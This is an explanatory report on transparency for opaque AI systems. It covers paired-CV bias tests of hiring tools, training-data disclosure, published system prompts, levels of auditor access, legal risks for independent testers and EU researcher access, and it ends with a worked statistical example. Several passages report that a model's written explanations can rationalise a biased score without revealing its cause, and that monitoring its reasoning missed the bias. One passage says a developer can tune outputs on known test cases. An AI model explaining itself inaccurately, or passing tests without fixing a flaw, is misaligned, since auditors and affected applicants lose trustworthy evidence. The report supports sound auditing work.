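# Transparency for opaque AI systems: outside bias testing, training-data disclosure and published system prompts

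## What can be learned about an AI system without explaining it

Transparency in artificial intelligence usually means information that lets people outside a company judge an AI system. Much of the research on it tries to explain how a system computes its answers, but three practical measures don't require that explanation. Outsiders can test for bias by measuring whether a system treats groups of people, or viewpoints, differently when it should not. The developer, the organisation that trains the underlying model, can disclose what data it used. The deployer, which puts the model into a product or uses it to make decisions, can publish the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text and that the user normally never sees. All three measures suit opaque systems, meaning those whose inner computation nobody can interpret as reasons, whose owners keep them closed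 to outsiders, or both.

Hiring illustrates what can be learned from each measure. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a Society for Human Resource Management figure that about one in four organisations use automation or AI in hiring. Suppose an employer uses a tool containing a language model to rank applicants for an accounting job. Two applicants have the same degree and certificates and seven years of similar experience, but one is ranked ninth and the other fortieth. The employer interviews the top twenty, and the applicant in fortieth place wants to know why she was ranked so low.

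An outside tester can check an AI system for hiring bias by submitting many pairs of CVs that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as the name. The design comes from research on human employers, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out identical CVs under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied it to fourteen language models, with over 24,000 paired job postings per model. The older bias in favour of white-sounding names had reversed. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no gap or a gap in favour of Black-sounding names, and the significant gaps ran from 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points. Nobody could spot an effect that small by comparing two applicants, and anyone relying on older findings would have guessed the wrong direction. The paper's hypothesis for the reversal is that developers' later adjustments to their models overcorrected for patterns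 in the original data, but outputs alone cannot confirm this.

A tester also finds only the effects of details she thought to vary. Removing names from CVs may not remove demographic bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) studies bias that enters through subtle sociocultural markers in CVs without names.

Training-data disclosure could help the applicant see where a bias might come from. If the vendor adjusted the model using the employer's hiring decisions from the past ten years, a decent summary would mention this, and she would have good reason to suspect that the tool reproduces the preferences of whoever did the hiring. She could not confirm this from the summary alone, because a list of sources does not show what the model learned from any of them.

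If a system prompt tells the model to prefer candidates with unbroken employment, anyone who reads it can see, without running a test, that it would disadvantage people who took time off to raise children. Reassuring instructions are less reliable evidence. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that instructions against bias worked in simplified tests but stopped working once the researchers added realistic context, such as details of actual companies. *Position is Power* (2025) found more bias across six commercial models when information about a demographic group was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The prompt therefore shows what the deployer asked for, but someone still has to test what the model does.

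With all three measures in place, the applicant might learn that the tool scores names like hers slightly lower, that its vendor tuned it on the firm's past hires and that its prompt penalises career gaps. She would not know which of these put her in fortieth place. Rerunning her CV with the gap filled in would get her closer, because it would show whether that one change moves her rank, but it would not explain why the tool ranked her original CV as it did.

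### From training text to a ranked CV

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input text. To set the weights during training, software feeds in a stretch of text, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a model that can continue almost any text fluently.

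*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six sources of training text: public datasets, pages the developer's software collects from the web, records of people using the developer's products, licensed material, text people write to order, and synthetic text from other models. Post-training follows the main training and refines the model for particular tasks, often by rewarding the answers human raters prefer. Developers increasingly rely on this stage for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international report of that name.

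The weights normally stay fixed in deployment. Each time the hiring tool scores a CV, the deployer's software assembles one long text. The system prompt comes first, followed by the rest of the hidden context (the material the user doesn't see): the job description, retrieved documents and descriptions of software tools the model may call. The text also includes the CV. The model generates the score one token at a time, and only this text, the weights and a little deliberate randomness determine the result. The same model can therefore be used for both a hiring tool and a homework tutor by giving it different text.

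An engineer with full access could print every weight and every intermediate result behind the applicant's score, but she would see only billions of multiplications and additions. No programmer wrote a line that subtracts points for a career gap. Any such penalty is spread over a great many weights, each of which is also used in unrelated computations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of these internals, can pick out some patterns that match recognisable concepts, and *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness* uses such methods to reduce bias in hiring decisions. Finding a pattern that corresponds to race still falls far short of fully explaining why one CV came ninth and another fortieth.

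Asking the tool to explain itself does not help much either. A language model will readily defend a score in two or three sentences, but *Small Changes, Big Impact* cites earlier work by Turpin and colleagues showing that such explanations can rationalise a biased decision without exposing its cause. The interpretability study checked this in a setting where a model gave Black and female candidates a 10–11% higher interview rate. Monitoring the model's written reasoning did not detect the bias in the 63 CVs for which changing the demographic signal flipped the decision.

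### What nobody can read and what companies do not show

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which looks at systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, separates three sources of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics and scale of machine-learning algorithms themselves. Clearer writing can help with the audience's technical illiteracy. Secrecy and unreadable computation are harder to address, and each needs a different remedy. No law can compel an explanation that nobody has, but a law can make a company disclose a list of data sources or a system prompt, since both are in files its staff can already read.

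If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, but they are no easier to interpret than before, and the developer may still disclose nothing about the training data.

Training-data disclosure and prompt publication directly reduce secrecy. Outside testing measures how a system behaves, which doesn't require understanding its internal computation. Secrecy can still limit this testing, because the company usually decides how much access a tester gets, from ordinary use of the product to something much closer to the access its own staff have.

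Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask whom an AI disclosure is for and what decisions it might inform. The answers differ a good deal between the measures:

| Measure | Object disclosed | Question it answers | Who can use the answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside bias test | Outputs for inputs that the tester chose | Does the system treat groups differently, and by how much? | Regulators, employers choosing a tool, researchers, rejected applicants' lawyers | The cause; any trait the tester did not vary; later versions of the system |
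| Training-data disclosure | Sources and kinds of data | What went into the model? | Copyright holders, privacy regulators, researchers, deployers | The effect of a source on any one output; often, whether a particular book or article is there |
| Published system prompt | The deployer's standing instructions | What did the deployer ask the model to do? | Users, journalists, business customers, regulators | Whether the model complies; the rest of the hidden context |

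### How much companies disclose now

Most companies disclose little. The broadest measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that can serve as the base for many products. The third edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its use. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers and an AI agent searched public documents in parallel. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then respond, which raised scores by 9.71 points on average.

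The mean score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall in scores since 2024 is hard to interpret because the test, the companies and the participation rate all changed. Wan and colleagues added 55 new indicators, reworked 36 and kept only 9 unchanged, and they deliberately made several stricter. The four companies new to the index all scored in the bottom half. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. This drop matters because companies' own reports score about twice as high as reports by the researchers, partly because they contain facts that no outsider could have found.

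Even so, scores fell for seven of the nine companies scored in both years, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Some companies disclosed less than before, which stricter marking does not explain. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave the size of its training corpus as 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure for its newer model in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. So the decline looks real, but the 17-point figure is a poor measure of its size.

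Companies score lowest on training data. Five indicators cover the data's properties: its size, languages and subject domains, whether any third party has access to it, and whether the description would let an outsider replicate it. Companies average 15% on these, and eight of the thirteen score zero. They average 31% on the twelve indicators about how they acquire data. Only IBM names the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported widely on licensing deals. IBM is also the only company that gives outsiders such as auditors access to the data, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Companies that publish their models' weights score somewhat higher on average, but DeepSeek and Alibaba both do and score only 32 and 26 overall.

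Companies give reasons for withholding information. Google cites the risk that attackers could plant harmful material in data sources they know about. Anthropic's standard answer, given for 27 of the 100 indicators, is that the information is proprietary. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data. Despite these pressures, IBM earned every point on training data, so companies evidently have some choice. The Stanford centres behind the index have partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers state that these did not affect the scoring, and Google's score of 41 gives little sign of favouritism. Companies are little more open about system prompts than about training data. In a late-2025 review of eight companies, the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and xAI published any for their leading systems.

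The index's page still lists the December 2025 edition as current, so these scores are a year old. They predate August 2026, the start date for penalties under the European Union's AI Act. The Act and a California law both require developers to describe their training data publicly. Wan and colleagues expect the European requirement to raise scores in the next edition.

The most useful count of outside testing covers AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating software with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, drawn from public documents and correspondence with the developers. Eleven of the 30 advertise the automation of business work such as human resources, sales or IT support. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30, and found such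 testing documented for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. HubSpot, which sells a tool for building business agents, reports that an outside firm tried to break into its system, but publishes neither the method nor the results.

A blank entry means only that nothing was public, and some of those 23 developers may have commissioned confidential tests. Filled entries could also overstate how much bias testing took place, because they cover safety testing in general. The developers had four weeks to correct their entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* still describes a snapshot from 31 December 2025, with no later edition.

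The evaluations that developers publish mostly cover the underlying model. Only four of the 30 agents come with a safety document about the agent itself. Leon Staufer, the lead author, argues in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that critical behaviour emerges from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from its model. Similarly, for the accounting job, even an impeccable bias test from the model's developer would not cover the vendor's prompt or the company documents that the employer added. Realistic context of that kind made the anti-bias instructions fail.

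## Getting access to test a system for bias

Developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, according to the University of Cambridge, so evidence of bias often has to come from outsiders, who can test only what they can reach. Outsiders with different access could settle different questions about the same hiring tool. The lawyer for the woman ranked fortieth for the accounting job may have only the vendor's website. A university researcher can pay to query the underlying model, and a regulator may be able to demand the employer's records.

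| Access | What the tester gets | Bias questions it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The finished service, with its system prompt, filters and retrieved documents in place | Does the service people actually use treat matched inputs differently? | Which component causes the difference |
| Programming interface (API) | Automated queries to the model, under a system prompt the tester writes | How large is the average difference between groups, and how does it vary with the prompt? | Whether a deployer's product behaves the same way |
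| Interface with probabilities or fine-tuning | The probability of each possible next token, or the ability to train the model further | Is there a difference too small to change most answers? Does a suppressed bias return after more training? | How the model computes the biased answer |
| Weights | A complete copy of the model | Does the model represent a trait internally, and does altering that representation change its decisions? | The behaviour of the product built around the model |
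| Records of real decisions | Who applied, how the tool scored them and whom the employer chose | Did real applicants from different groups fare differently? | Whether the tool caused the gap |

The public product and the ordinary API both give black-box access, meaning that the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. A test of the product measures what applicants face, but the vendor can change the prompt or a filter overnight, and entering CVs by hand is slow. Through an API, the tester's software can submit thousands of CVs under one fixed prompt, but the tester writes that prompt, and it may be quite unlike the vendor's.

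Access to probabilities greatly reduces the number of queries needed to detect small differences. Suppose a model recommends an interview 62% of the time for one version of a CV and 58% of the time for the other. A tester who sees only "yes" or "no" would need roughly 2,300 answers per version for a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If the interface reports token probabilities and the model answers immediately, she can get both figures with two queries. She would still need to test many different CVs to find out whether the gap extends beyond this one.

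A tester who has a model's weights can check whether the model internally represents a personal trait, such as someone's politics. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. From outputs alone, she can only collect examples, but with the weights she can train a classifier to guess from the model's internal activity whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, she has stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. If it succeeds, she learns less, because a model can represent something without using it. The method would seldom clear a hiring tool of bias, since the name on a CV is part of the text the model processes and the classifier would usually succeed.

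Access to a model's weights also doesn't let an auditor examine the rest of the system. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee who tells a workplace support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. One component retrieves his messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and an open-weight model then writes a reply. The passing complaint ends in a formal report. An auditor who examined only the open-weight model would miss the components that led to the complaint being treated as a crisis. Testing only the whole service would reveal the result but not how it came about.

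Records of real decisions are the only direct evidence of what happened to actual applicants. If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's selection rate is 0.75 of the men's. New York City's audit law for hiring tools relies on this figure, called the impact ratio. The ratio cannot show that the tool caused the gap, because the men and women who applied may have differed in experience. A paired test removes such differences but uses invented applicants, so a thorough investigation would use both methods.

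### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets a tester only send inputs and see outputs, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts so many possible inputs that the tester has to guess which ones matter. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions they can't prove that there are none. The tester also can't examine components separately, so if a chatbot refuses to rank certain CVs, she can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter.

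They also warn that black-box results can mislead. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its underlying reasoning, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. When a test does find a problem, it gives developers little help in fixing it. The main remedy is to train the model on the examples it got wrong, which may not remove the cause.

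*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, the weaker form of access, is the minimum for an informative audit because outputs are concrete evidence about the specific system being tested. Testers can choose new inputs instead of relying on past cases, and the same method works regardless of the system's internal workings. The paper overstates the reliability of the results when it describes them as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is true only if the test conditions match those of real use.

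Published findings support the reply. Researchers compared outputs to find both the reversed racial gap in hiring and the effect of putting group information in the system prompt. Even in the interpretability study, researchers measured the gap in interview rates that way, and used the model's internals to reduce it. But published findings are a biased sample, because researchers can't publish findings that require a model's weights if the developer keeps them secret. A shortage of such findings is therefore partly a result of the restriction.

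Much of Casper and colleagues' evidence concerns rare, worst-case failures, such as strange strings of text that defeat a model's safeguards. A bias test usually estimates an average over a defined set of inputs, which sampling does well. Black-box access is therefore enough to show that a tool scores accounting CVs lower when they carry one group's names, and by how much. Tests done with only that access are poor evidence for a vendor's claim that its tool is free of bias, and they can't show why a gap exists. Casper and colleagues ask auditors to state what access they had, which is sensible in every case because readers can't otherwise tell which of these claims an audit supports.

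Companies have an interest in the outcome of this argument. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said that input–output testing and similar methods would always verify a system's performance better than direct access to source code, according to Casper and colleagues, who call the claim unsubstantiated.

### Legal risks for an uninvited tester

Anyone with an account can start submitting CVs, but the company's terms of service may forbid what a test requires. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others ruled out much research on model flaws, including attempts to bypass safeguards. Comparing CVs would rarely require bypassing safeguards, but testing whether a model writes more abuse about one ethnic group than another probably would. Tests of hiring websites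 usually involve inventing people, and such sites often prohibit false profiles.

In the United States, researchers worried that breaking these terms might be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization". Two computer scientists at Northeastern University, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, wanted to create fictitious job seekers and jobs on hiring sites to check whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. They planned to label every profile and advert as fake and pay any fees. They and others sued the government in 2016, arguing that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech.

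In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that Wilson and Mislove's plans were not criminal. The government had argued that breaching even one term of service could be a crime if a homepage notice made access conditional on that term. The court disagreed, partly because terms are long, change often and give poor warning of a crime, and partly because each website owner would in effect be writing criminal law. Under its reading, a user accesses a website without authorisation only by bypassing an "authentication gate", such as a password check that confirms a person's right to the information. Wilson and Mislove would not bypass such a gate, because they would log in with accounts they had created themselves.

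The decision gives testers limited protection. The court dismissed the case as moot without ruling on free speech, and it noted that breaking terms could still have consequences under civil law. It also left open whether a company can withdraw permission by sending an individual a cease-and-desist letter, so a tester who receives one should get legal advice before continuing. Testers should also avoid using someone else's credentials. The court ordered further briefing on the research plans, and it noted in its opinion that Wilson had once used borrowed business information to get into a hiring site. The law firm ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) points out that the decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

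The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave the CFAA another narrow reading in August 2026. Amazon had obtained an order against Perplexity, whose Comet Assistant operates websites on a user's behalf. The court lifted the order, reasoning that the assistant is a tool and that the user is therefore the one accessing Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). This could help an organisation that builds testing software for others to run, but it does much less for a researcher who runs the software herself, since she is the user. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it and added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users.

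Companies can also sue over those terms. In 2023, X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had scraped the platform (collected data from it automatically) for research criticising X for leaving up what CCDH considered disinformation. A California federal judge dismissed the claims on 25 March 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute and other civil liberties groups had argued that companies should not use contract claims to punish criticism or to recover damages for harm to their reputation alone, according to the institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. If X's approach succeeded, a tester who had accepted the terms might have to pay for the commercial damage done by an accurate report.

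X appealed. The ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) supports both CCDH and the European Climate Foundation, the other nonprofit in the case. The Ninth Circuit heard argument around the end of September 2026, and Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* describes the judges as sceptical. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The court did not appear to have ruled by early December. Even if the defendants win, they will have spent more than three years in litigation.

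A critic may also face a suit abroad. X is suing Media Matters, another watchdog, in Ireland over an allegedly defamatory article. Varona (2025), in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*, reports that Media Matters had waited too long to bring the dispute to California, so the Ninth Circuit lifted an order blocking the Irish case.

A company can stop a test without going to court by closing the tester's account. Longpre and colleagues knew of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so the most. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. In the case they describe, Reid Southen, an artist whose tests showed Midjourney reproducing copyrighted images, lost his account repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Unrefunded subscriptions soon cost him hundreds of dollars,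 and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Southen is a co-author of the paper, so these specific details come from the complainant.

### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two public promises that together would form a safe harbour for good-faith researchers. Under the legal promise, a company would not sue a researcher who follows its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat her work as authorised under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), waive any terms of service that prohibit the research, and bring no claim under US copyright law for circumventing technical protections. If somebody else sued her, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

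Under the technical promise, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would use a transparent appeals process to reinstate any it had wrongly suspended. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. Without the technical promise, a researcher protected from lawsuits could still lose the access her work depends on.

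In return, the researcher would test only the systems the rules cover, avoid disrupting them, and stay away from other people's data. If she came across any by accident, she would stop, report it at once and delete her copies. She would also report flaws promptly and, where the rules required it, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Confidentiality suits software security better than bias, because a security flaw becomes more dangerous when attackers learn of it, while applicants ranked by a biased tool could benefit from knowing immediately.

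In early 2024, Meta's and Anthropic's policies each reserved "final and sole discretion" for the company to judge whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a company embarrassed by a finding could decide afterwards that the researcher had broken the rules. Longpre and colleagues consider removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. Under their proposal, a researcher would instead have to be able to justify her conduct in court. They argue that malicious users would gain nothing, since anyone who broke the law or the reporting rules would lose the protection.

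The promises would not bind prosecutors. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that "good-faith security research should not be charged", but its definition covers testing for security flaws and vulnerabilities. Testing whether a model prefers certain names doesn't clearly qualify. Longpre and colleagues extend the definition to any unwanted behaviour and recommend that governments add protection against criminal liability for tests that might produce illegal content.

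At the time of the proposal, OpenAI had gone furthest. After reading an early draft, it extended its existing safe harbour from security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. Anthropic's and Meta's safe harbours covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says that participants must still follow its usage policies. It directs anyone who thinks their suspension was a mistake to appeal through the help centre, though OpenAI itself decides the appeal.

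### Company researcher programmes

A tester can also ask a company for help with the cost. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year, and lists fairness and representation among its topics of interest. Applicants must be affiliated with a university or other research organisation, or work for a nonprofit that conducts research. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and checks whether each proposal fits its research priorities. The credits work only on publicly available models, so they make a test cheaper but give the researcher no more access than a paying customer has.

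Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a similar scheme, which offers free credits for research on safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. These may or may not include bias in hiring. The programme does not give access to non-public or experimental models.

Eligibility rules can also exclude whole disciplines. Another OpenAI scheme, which provides ChatGPT for academic work, opened for applications on 23 November 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* limits eligibility to the natural sciences, mathematics, engineering and computer science. A computer scientist who studies discrimination could apply, but a sociologist or an employment lawyer could not.

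Some of the most useful data comes with the most conditions. In June 2026, OpenAI invited proposals for its Economic Research Exchange, which gives selected researchers access to product and usage data under a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026). Each project receives $25,000 plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant. Suggested questions include how AI changes employers' hiring and screening, and who is failing to benefit from AI. Participants design and analyze their studies independently, but they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists and submit publications to an agreed OpenAI review process.

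OpenAI says the review is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". An outsider could check whether a paper gets a number wrong or reveals someone's identity, but "appropriate context" is vague enough that a company could invoke it against almost any unwelcome finding. The call for proposals includes no deadline for the review and no independent appeal. A researcher who accepts the terms gives the company a say in when and how her results appear, though none of this shows that OpenAI has blocked a paper.

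A company's power to choose who tests its system may threaten independence more than its power to delay publication, because it leaves less evidence. Researchers know when a company delays their finished paper, but if it turns down the researcher most likely to find a problem, nobody learns what she would have found. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's staff helped people get into its programmes, and that some applicants heard nothing back. They draw on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, and part of this evidence may be out of date, since OpenAI now promises to email applicants once it has reviewed their proposals. The company still chooses among them by its own priorities.

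Companies have good reasons to be cautious about giving researchers access. People tell chatbots about their health, finances and employers, and OpenAI will not share conversation data with Exchange researchers under any circumstances. Leaked model weights would expose trade secrets and could help people misuse the model. Reviewing applications takes staff time, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that backlogs may explain some of the unanswered applications. The terms of service that obstruct researchers also give companies grounds to remove malicious users.

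These reasons justify safeguards, but they don't require the company to pick the researchers or review their conclusions. Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors deep access while keeping the weights on the company's servers. An auditor could write her tests on a mock version of the model and submit them for the company to run on the real one. She could also work on the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, could cover what she learns. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet worked out how to design an interface that is at once comprehensive, flexible and secure.

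Longpre and colleagues propose handing the choice of researchers to universities, nonprofits or a public body such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. Each organisation would admit its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse traced to its access keys. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still choose a few friendly partners and exclude its critics.

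### Access through European law

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the company does not decide which researchers get access. The article applies to very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission (2025) describes two routes for researchers who study systemic risks in the Union. Those who meet the basic conditions, including people at nonprofits, can get data that is already publicly accessible on the service. For non-public data, researchers need approval from a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator responsible for the Act.

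The second route works as follows:

1. The researcher identifies the service and the data she needs, using the information that platforms and regulators have to publish about available datasets. The Irish regulator, in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, specifies that a request must be limited in scope and necessary and proportionate to the research.
2. She applies through an online portal, as Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* requires her to demonstrate affiliation with a research organisation, independence from commercial interests and the ability to keep the data secure.
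3. She can send the application to the regulator in the country where the platform is established, which for some companies is Ireland. Or she can apply to the regulator in her own country, which forwards it, according to Mondaq.
4. The regulator decides whether she and her project qualify. It can end her access later if she stops meeting the conditions.

The Commission adopted the detailed rules on 2 July 2025, and the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published them on 9 October.

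The main limitation for a bias tester is that Article 40 covers only designated services. Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* named the nineteen companies that had designated services in July 2025. OpenAI was not among them, so a researcher could not then use Article 40 to obtain records from ChatGPT. Google, Microsoft, Meta and X were on the list and all offer chatbots, but the duty applies to their designated platforms and search engines, and a separate chatbot app isn't covered just because it has the same owner. The Commission can designate more services, so an applicant should check the current list.

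LinkedIn was also on the list, and Wilson and Mislove named it in their lawsuit. A researcher in their position could now ask a European regulator for internal data on how the site ranks candidates, if she could show that her project concerned a systemic risk. The accounting-job tool would almost certainly fall outside the Act, because its vendor sells software to employers and doesn't run a very large platform.

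Regulators can also request data from these companies, under the first paragraph of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (Van de Kerkhof, *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, 2025). *European Commission Adopts Rules on Researcher Data Access under the DSA* (2025), by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, describes the purpose as regulatory supervision. An authority can therefore obtain internal data without the vetting that researchers face. A rejected applicant would benefit only if the authority investigated the system that ranked her and then acted on the results or published them.

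## Running a bias test and reading the result

A tester with access to the tool that ranked the accounting applicants still has to decide what to compare, how often to run the comparison and how large a difference matters. A bad choice can hide a real gap or produce a false one. She should make these choices before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to keep whichever version of the test showed a gap.

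### The steps of a paired test

1. Name the decision and the groups. "Is the tool biased?" is too vague to test. "Does the tool shortlist applicants with Black-sounding names less often than applicants with white-sounding names?" is specific enough. The choice of output matters too, because a bias can move from one output to another. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models whether to fund a startup and with how much money. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its 2026 successor did so 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, the gap in amounts fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. A tester who looked only at those amounts would have reported an improvement.

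2. Choose the comparison. The tester can submit the two versions of a CV separately, or show the model several applications and ask for a ranking. When Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to rank four copies of one application under different names, the models tied all four every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties revealed nothing about race. A useful ranking test mixes applications of different quality, and puts each group's names equally often at every quality level and in every place on the list. The order matters because the models moved whichever candidate came first up by about a tenth of a rank.

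3. Build the pairs. Change the name and nothing else, use several names for each group, and spread them evenly across the CVs. In one of their side checks, Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally put Black names on weaker applications. This produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 standard deviations, which shrank to 0.01 once they compared like with like. It also helps to include control pairs with two names from the same group, which should show no gap, and to plant an artificial gap to check that the test can find one. Vohra and Ravikiran recovered 0.48 of a planted gap of 0.50, but could not reliably tell planted gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

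4. Fix the version and the settings. Record the model's exact identifier, the date, the system prompt, any retrieved documents, whether the model reasons before it answers, and the temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Log the version name that comes back with each answer as well, since the provider may not have served the version the tester requested.

5. Repeat some runs. The same CV can get different answers, even at temperature zero, and submitting identical CVs twice shows how often this happens. Repeats do not count as new pairs, however. A thousand runs of one CV reveal a lot about that CV and little about any other.

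6. Analyse every answer, including refusals and answers in the wrong format. Facchini found 251 badly formatted answers among some 248,000. In one run they clustered among particular kinds of founder, so discarding them would have biased the estimate.

7. Report enough for someone else to repeat the test: the prompt, the names, the version, the date and the type of access. List all the comparisons, including those that found nothing, and state the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected.

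### Selection rates, impact ratios and chance

A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the system selects, for example by shortlisting them. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. A smaller difference in selection rates may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), guidance from the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, discussed how existing requirements might apply to AI selection tools.

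In an invented example, a tester submits 1,000 pairs of CVs to a hiring tool. The CVs in each pair are identical except that version A has a name from one group and version B has a name from another. The tool shortlists 300 of the A versions and 240 of the B versions.

| | B shortlisted | B rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortlisted | 190 | 110 | 300 |
| A rejected | 50 | 650 | 700 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

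The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio is 24/30 = 0.80. This just meets the four-fifths threshold, so a tester who stopped there might report no problem.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference. It leaves out the 840 pairs in which both versions got the same result, because they show no preference either way. If the names made no difference, each of the other 160 pairs would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. With *b* pairs favouring A and *c* favouring B, the calculation is:

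z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (110 − 50) / √160 = 60 / 12.6 ≈ 4.7

A test statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. In 160 tosses, a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 110 to 50 about twice in a million attempts, so the names almost certainly affected the results. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in selection rates runs from 3.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

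Suppose she had submitted only 100 pairs and got the same rates, with A shortlisted 30 times and B 24 times, and 11 pairs favouring A and 5 favouring B. The impact ratio is still 0.80, but z is only 6/√16 = 1.5. Sixteen fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about one time in five, so this result neither establishes a gap nor rules one out. The interval runs from B being ahead by about 2 points to A being ahead by about 14.

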